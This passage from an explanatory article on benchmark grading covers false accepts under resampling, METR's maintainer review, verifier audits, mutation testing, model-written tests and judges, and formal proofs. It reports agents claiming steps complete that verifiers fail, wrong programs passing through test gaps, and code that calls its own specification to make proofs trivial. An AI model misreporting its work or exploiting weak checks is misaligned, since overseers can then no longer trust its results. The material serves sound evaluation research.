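| Submissions that changed rank | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% with the stronger tests. Adding the largest gain from the relaxed tests would give 74.2%, but that isn't a corrected score, because combining the two errors requires the numbers of false accepts and false rejects, and neither study reports them.

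Aggarwal and Hu's gains are an upper bound, because each submission also gained two to six tasks when they forced a model to loosen tests that seemed fair. Yu and colleagues' figure may likewise include some correct patches that failed an overly strict test.

The studies also regraded different sets of patches, so none ran the stronger tests on the patches that passed the relaxed ones. If the stronger tests rejected 20% of those patches, the same share as among the originally passing patches, a gain of 60 tasks would shrink to 48. The real loss could be larger, because the flagged tasks are harder. A single task can also have both faults, such as a test that requires one specific error message but never checks whether the program handles missing data.

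A combined correction would require running every patch, whether it originally passed or failed, against one set of repaired tests that is both strict and fair. The two studies show that the leaderboard's order is unreliable, but without such a correction they don't establish whether its scores are too high or too low overall.

### Resampling until something passes

False accepts cause more trouble when a system keeps generating answers until one passes. With the error rates from the first example, the share of accepted answers that are correct is:

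```
p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)
```

For a model with *p* = 0.60, this is 0.456/0.49, so 93% of its accepted answers are correct. For a model with *p* = 0.10, it is 0.076/0.1525, so about half of them are wrong. More attempts make it likelier that an answer passes, but they don't make an accepted answer any more likely to be correct:

| Attempts allowed | Some answer passes | The accepted answer is correct |
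|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 8% |
| 10 | 81% | 40% |
| 30 | 99% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

The last column counts all tasks, including those where no attempt passes. With 30 attempts, the weaker model's reported success rate would be 99%, but it would deliver fewer correct answers than the stronger model does in one attempt.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that real models have such a ceiling. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the larger EvalPlus test sets as the standard of correctness. They generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. In one false accept, a function that should return the positive numbers in a list first converted decimals to whole numbers.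 It passed because the original tests used only whole numbers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. The formula predicts this pattern even if the tests reject an equal share of every model's wrong programs, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues may be right in their suggestion that weaker models write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests, but this result doesn't establish it. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

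In the table above, every task is equally hard, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays at about half. Stroebl and colleagues found that in real benchmarks this share rises with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks pass first and the hard ones remain. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each easy task and a 1% chance of solving each hard one, with equal numbers of each. With the same error rates as in the table, 12% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong, and the share rises to 46% with unlimited attempts.

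A wrong program that passes can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct accepted program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. In some cases it was zero, so it was better not to use the model. In the example with *p* = 0.10, zero attempts is best at any penalty of 1 or more, because about half the accepted answers are wrong.

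These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier and assumed that the tests never reject a correct program. The best number of attempts varied between models and was much higher for some when the penalty was low. The ceiling applies to models of any age whenever a verifier accepts some wrong answers, but it matters less for a strong model that usually succeeds on its first attempt.

When a verifier returns a score instead of pass or fail, its operator has some control over the accuracy ceiling through the choice of passing mark. Raising the mark usually lowers *a*, the share of wrong answers accepted, and raises *b*, the share of correct answers rejected. If *a* fell from 8.5% to 1% while *b* rose from 24% to 50%, 85% of the weaker model's accepted answers would be correct instead of 50%, but the system would need about 17 attempts per accepted answer instead of 7. *ROC-n-reroll* proves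 that the accuracy of resampling on a given problem depends entirely on this trade-off, and confirms its predictions with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems.

### Would maintainers merge the passing patches?

All these calculations treat a candidate as correct if it meets the specification. METR's March 2026 study applied the stricter standard of whether a project's maintainers would merge the patch.

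METR's four maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which account for 95 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the 296 patches. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality.

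Since the maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 merged human patches, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which adjusts a rate of 34% to 50%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.32. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch and that they reject mergeable patches equally often whether a person or a model wrote them. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted rate between 43% and 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

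After the adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches.

The review differed from normal practice in ways that could widen or narrow the gap. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests. They ignored the usual requirement to include new tests, which helped the agents. They may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the agents look worse.

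Merge rates also rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than benchmark scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. For models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points per year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, 61% of the failed patches passed relaxed tests, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Aggarwal and Hu deliberately chose tasks with suspect tests, and a maintainer can reject a patch that resolves the issue because the code is poor. Because METR's sample covered only 27 issues, the true share of issues with valid failed patches could also be as high as 19%.

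## Building and auditing a verifier

Researchers found most of the grading errors described in the previous sections after the scores were public. An author can catch many such errors before release by running the verifier on candidates they already know to be correct or incorrect.

### Five trials with known candidates

Zhang and colleagues used such candidates in their 2026 audit. A reliable verifier should get through five trials:

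1. The reference passes.
2. A no-op and every near-miss fail.
3. Harmless variants of the reference, such as a run with an extra lookup, pass.
4. Deleting any one check from the verifier changes its verdict on at least one candidate.
5. Three runs on the same candidates give the same verdicts.

Suppose an agent has to move every invoice over 1,000 euros from an inbox to an empty review folder and leave the rest alone. The inbox contains invoice A for 900 euros, B for 1,000 and C for 1,500, so only C should move. The verifier receives the contents of both folders before and after the run:

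```
def verify(before, after):
    large = {n: v for n, v in before["inbox"].items() if v > 1000}
    small = {n: v for n, v in before["inbox"].items() if v <= 1000}
    check1 = all(after["review"].get(n) == v for n, v in large.items())
    check2 = all(after["inbox"].get(n) == v for n, v in small.items())
    check3 = not any(n in after["inbox"] for n in large)
    return check1 and check2 and check3
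```

Check 1 looks for the large invoices in the review folder, check 2 looks for the small ones in the inbox, and check 3 makes sure that no large one is still in the inbox.

| Candidate | Right verdict | Checks it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Moves C (the reference) | Pass | None |
| Copies C, then deletes the original | Pass | None |
| Does nothing | Fail | 1 and 3 |
| Deletes C | Fail | 1 |
| Moves B and C | Fail | 2 |
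| Copies C and leaves the original | Fail | 3 |
| Moves C and copies B | Fail | None |

The last row is a false accept, because no check covers extra invoices in the review folder. The author can fix this by changing check 1 to `after["review"] == large`. But moving B and C then fails both checks 1 and 2, so deleting check 2 would not change any verdict in the table. The author needs another candidate that fails only check 2, such as one that moves C and deletes A.

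When a verdict differs from the expected one, the candidate may be at fault instead of the verifier, so Zhang and colleagues examine every mismatch by hand. They also note that passing the trials shows only that a verifier separates the candidates its author built, not every candidate an agent could produce.

Near-misses are most informative when they fall close to the boundary between right and wrong. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tests numeric tolerances by shifting one number in a correct output. Shifts of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 times the tolerance should pass, and shifts of 1.01, 1.1, 2 and 10 times should fail. The verifier accepted all 7,065 valid outputs near the boundary.

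None of the trials can expose an error that the verifier shares with the reference. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 verifier defects, nearly all of which its authors had first blamed on the model. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which turned out to contain a scale factor missing from the specification. Identical failures are a useful warning, but they don't prove that the reference is wrong. In another case, the reference was right even though four candidates had all produced the same conflicting number.

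### Mutation testing

Software testers have long used *mutation testing*, in which they make small changes to a working program and measure the share of these near-misses, called mutants, that their tests reject. *GameEngineBench* (2026) did this with 567 mutants for 72 tasks, and its hidden tests rejected 550 (97.0%). The rate for new bugs is probably lower, because the benchmark had already used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests.

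A test suite that fails every program would reject all the mutants, so *TestSuiteBench* (2026) also measures the share of tests that the reference passes. A good test suite should accept any harmless variant, including the mutants that behave exactly like the original program.

Mutants can also show how many random tests a verifier needs. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026), which deals with student programs, makes mutants by changes such as replacing `<` with `<=`, then determines how many random inputs it takes to expose them.

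The deletion trial applies the same idea to the verifier itself. *VerifierBench* (2026) made 1,410 altered verifiers for 222 tasks, for example by removing a required check or accepting every candidate. Its labeled test cases exposed all of them, but the benchmark kept only tasks that passed this screening.

Finding a missing check requires altering correct runs and seeing whether the verifier still accepts them, because deleting existing checks can't reveal one that was never there. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) did this and found that in two of five AppWorld task templates where repeating an action changes the data, the tests accepted a run that performed the action twice. Counting the new records caught the repeated action without rejecting any correct run.

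### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Some faults lie outside the verifier. The checklist that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 covers the whole benchmark in three parts:

- *Task validity* concerns the setup. Authors should state software versions, clear out data from earlier tasks, keep the answers away from the agent, and provide an automatic solution. They should also investigate odd results, such as an agent that fails only easy tasks.
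- *Outcome validity* concerns the grader, with separate items for each type. Authors of random tests, for instance, should vary the kinds of input and choose inputs that affect the output. Those who use a model judge should measure its accuracy and consistency.
- *Reporting* asks authors to estimate the effect of flaws they can't remove, and to publish baselines and statistical significance.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and none met every reporting item. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its random inputs but not the shape or memory layout of the arrays. This inflated the measured share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

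A near-miss can expose some of these flaws. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites, and one attack makes a database pause by running a `SLEEP` command. The grader searched the database log for `SLEEP`, so it accepted queries that contained the command but never ran it. This error inflated the agents' measured performance by 32.5%.

Other flaws appear only after release. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks stopped working because the websites had changed. A reference that passes at release may fail a year later, so operators need to repeat the trials.

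### Design choices that reduce both errors

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues test programs only through their public interface, such as the command line, a network protocol or a file format, so a correct program can have any internal structure. The Pylint test that imports `get_annotation` breaks this rule, whereas a test that compared the finished diagrams would accept a correct program with any helper functions. Zeng and colleagues inspect source code only to enforce requirements stated in the instructions, such as the programming language.

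They also draw the instructions and the verifier from the same independent source where they can. An agent asked to implement a new version of the Lua language gets the official specification, and the verifier runs Lua's official tests. This makes it less likely that a test requires something the agent couldn't know. The official tests still have gaps, because an interpreter whose `assert` never fails would run every test program to the end. The verifier therefore also includes programs that must stop with an error.

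A verifier should rely on the final state instead of the agent's account. When agents in *Multi-step SWE* reported a step as complete and named no shortcoming, the verifier failed the step 57% of the time. The failure rate for all steps was 65%, so the reports carried little information. Veritas, a tool by Zhang and colleagues for generating verifiers, uses the transcript only for requirements that the state can't settle. If no available evidence settles a requirement, the verifier leaves it unchecked.

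Veritas also instructs the model to use the loosest comparison that still separates right answers from wrong ones, such as checking the type of an error instead of its exact message. It is easy to make the comparison too loose. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must predict which positions in six protein sequences have an unnamed feature. In all the examples, these positions hold cysteine, one of the building blocks of proteins. Two other tools wrote verifiers that relied on a guessed answer, and both verifiers rejected the correct one. Veritas's verifiers checked only the format and whether each position held cysteine, and they judged all seven test candidates correctly. But they would also accept a correctly formatted list of the wrong cysteines, and none of the seven candidates was such a list.

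### Tests written by models

Models can write tests much faster than people, and coding agents already use their own tests to check their patches. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. It uses 82,579 patches that agents had written for 619 repository tasks, of which 27,749 had passed the official tests and 54,830 had failed. For each task, a model writes new tests, and the benchmark runs them on the buggy code, the gold patch and the agents' patches.

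| Model | Tests fail the buggy code and pass the gold patch | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |

The last column is an extremely strict measure because a single wrong verdict fails a task, and a task has about 133 agent patches on average. The differences among the top three models in that column could also be due to chance. The acceptance rates matter more. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only half the correct patches, and with error rates like these, a true 10-point gap between two agents would appear as about 4 points.

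Some of the disagreements may come from flaws in the official tests. Lu and colleagues removed tasks with weak or over-specified tests, but some of the remaining issues still leave details unstated. In one issue, users wanted the web server Caddy to accept several addresses in a setting. The issue doesn't specify whether the order of the addresses matters or whether an empty list should produce an error. The official tests check the order but don't require the error, while GPT-5.6 Sol's tests required the error but ignored the order.

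### Verifiers written by models

Zhang and colleagues had models write complete verifiers without seeing a reference solution, the official tests or any candidates. They measured agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If two graders each pass half the candidates, they would agree on half of them by chance, so agreement on 90% gives a kappa of 0.8. A missing verdict counts as wrong.

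With GLM-5.2 as the model, Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on TB-Science and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. Seven general-purpose agent programs using the same model scored from 0.16 to 0.73 on τ²-bench and from −0.04 to 0.39 on Terminal-Bench. Veritas's lead on τ²-bench could be due to chance, because two runs of the runner-up, Claude Code, differed by 0.08.

On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct work. They rejected 97% of the no-ops and 89% of the wrong candidates made by damaging the reference solution, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Few of these errors were due to missing verdicts, since only 7 of 189 candidates received no verdict.

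When Zhang and colleagues removed the authoring rules from the model's instructions, including the one about loose comparisons, kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25. The model wrote more checks and rejected more correct candidates. Like the results from Lu and colleagues, this suggests that models tend to add requirements that the task doesn't contain. Anyone who uses a model to write a verifier should therefore test the verifier on many varied correct candidates.

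### Model judges and rubrics

No program can reliably decide whether a report is clear or a presentation looks professional. For such work, benchmark authors often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria in ordinary language, and a model judges whether the work meets each one.

Model judges need the same trials as programs. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, has one judge that compares each answer with a list of facts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 500 tasks, with its randomness setting at zero:

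| Input to the judge | Right result | Tasks with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| The reference facts, word for word | All accepted | 25 |
| The same answer twice | Same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase | Accepted | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off, with a tolerance of 5% | Accepted | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off, with a tolerance of 5% | Rejected | 40 |

A better design would have the model find the number in the answer and a program compare it, because a few lines of code can apply a 5% tolerance exactly.

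In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare their judging system, Gandalf, with three others on 24 investment-banking tasks that involve files such as spreadsheets and presentations. Two bankers independently decided whether the agent's work met each of 2,464 criteria. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa = 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The study also tests the four systems on a private set of personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar.

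| System | What the model examines | Errors, banking | Errors, assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The files and tools, in any order it chooses | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | The transcript, including tool outputs | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, by a fixed procedure | 18.5% | 19.8% |

Extracted text worked well for finished documents but poorly for actions such as sending a message. Accuracy also varied by criterion, with Gandalf making errors on 4.8% of criteria about a single stated value and about 16% of those about visual style. Dücker and colleagues recommend giving judges domain guidance and the agent's own tools, but neither measurably improved Gandalf's accuracy on the banking tasks.

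The banking rubrics have about 103 criteria for each task, so a 9.2% error rate means about nine wrong verdicts per task. Some of these errors cancel out in an average score. If a task required every criterion to be met, a single false reject would fail correct work.

A model can also grade software by using it. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for 200 bugs in web applications. Its verifier agent opens the repaired application in a browser and follows written steps with explicit criteria for passing and failing, without ever seeing the source code. For the project-board tool Focalboard, the agent shares a board from one account, logs in to another, and checks whether the board appears in the sidebar. Separate steps check that nearby features still work.

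Yao and colleagues ran this verifier three times on every buggy version and every developer's fix. The pass rates were within one percentage point of the ideal, which is 0% for buggy versions and 100% for fixes, and the cheapest setup cost $0.16 per task. These candidates amount to a no-op and a reference, with no near-misses, so it is unknown how often the verifier accepts an incomplete repair. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues described the bugs to five agents, and about 96% of the resulting repairs passed, so the verifier wrongly rejected at most about 4% of them.

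### Machine-checked proof

The strictest grader for a program is a proof that a computer can check. The author writes a *formal specification*, which states in logic what the program must do. The model then supplies a program and a proof that it meets the specification for every permitted input. For the pair task, the specification could be:

```
for every list and target with a valid pair:
    there are positions i ≠ j such that
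    result = (nums[i], nums[j])  and  nums[i] + nums[j] = target
```

The self-pairing function can add a number to itself, so it can't be proved correct against a specification that requires `i ≠ j`. If the specification omits that condition, the function satisfies it, and the computer will accept the proof. A proof covers every input, including those a test might miss, so the main remaining risk is that the specification is incomplete or wrong.

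In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used agents to write formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Proving facts about an entire repository would be infeasible, so they modeled only the changed code and described the other functions it calls with *axioms*, statements assumed without proof. To test the specifications, they required the proof to succeed for the repaired code and fail for the buggy code and most mutants.

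They then measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests with different kinds of help. The ranges cover three proof systems:

| Help given to the model | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A proof checker, with the model writing its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A specification in structured English | 97.8% |

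The English specification helped at least as much as the formal ones, so the higher test scores come from the information in the specifications rather than from formal logic. The agents that wrote the specifications had seen the developer's fix and the hidden tests, so the specifications probably include details that the tests require but the issue omits.

Formal specifications have a clearer advantage in grading. When the formal specification was correct, requiring a valid proof as well as passing tests lowered the success rate by only 0.9 points on average. For patches written from the English specification, Ma and colleagues had a model search for inputs on which the patch behaved differently from the gold patch. Counting a patch as a failure when the model found such an input lowered the rate by 17.8 points. The same check lowered the unaided score from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues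 treat these patches as flawed, but the PatchDiff study found that a difference from the gold patch isn't necessarily an error.

Writing the specification is the hard part. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications, a panel of model judges approved only 56% of them. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the behavior that the issue required. Even if every statement in such a specification is true and the proof is valid, the patch may still fail on the missing part.

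Mutating verified code can show what its specification leaves open. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), 96 of 492 mutants of formally verified code still passed verification. Ten of these behaved the same as the original, and 32 made a checker reject more answers, which the specification allowed because it ruled out false accepts but not false rejects. A program can also call the specification itself to get its answer, which makes the proof trivial. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) flags such programs.

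A proof doesn't guarantee a working repository, because an axiom may misdescribe a function and the verified code may differ from the Python patch that users would run. Ma and colleagues compare their own reference solutions with the repository code on at least 100,000 generated inputs, and use three model judges to check agents' patches. So the last step of even the strictest grader depends on tests and judges. Proof also doesn't suit every change. Ma and colleagues couldn't create formal versions of 22 of 266 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, mostly because the patches only renamed or moved code.

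*Vero* (2026) lets an agent challenge a faulty specification by submitting a machine-checked proof that no program can satisfy it or that its requirements contradict each other. This exposes impossible specifications, but not ones that are too weak. For example, the pair specification without `i ≠ j` is easy to satisfy, so there is no contradiction to prove.
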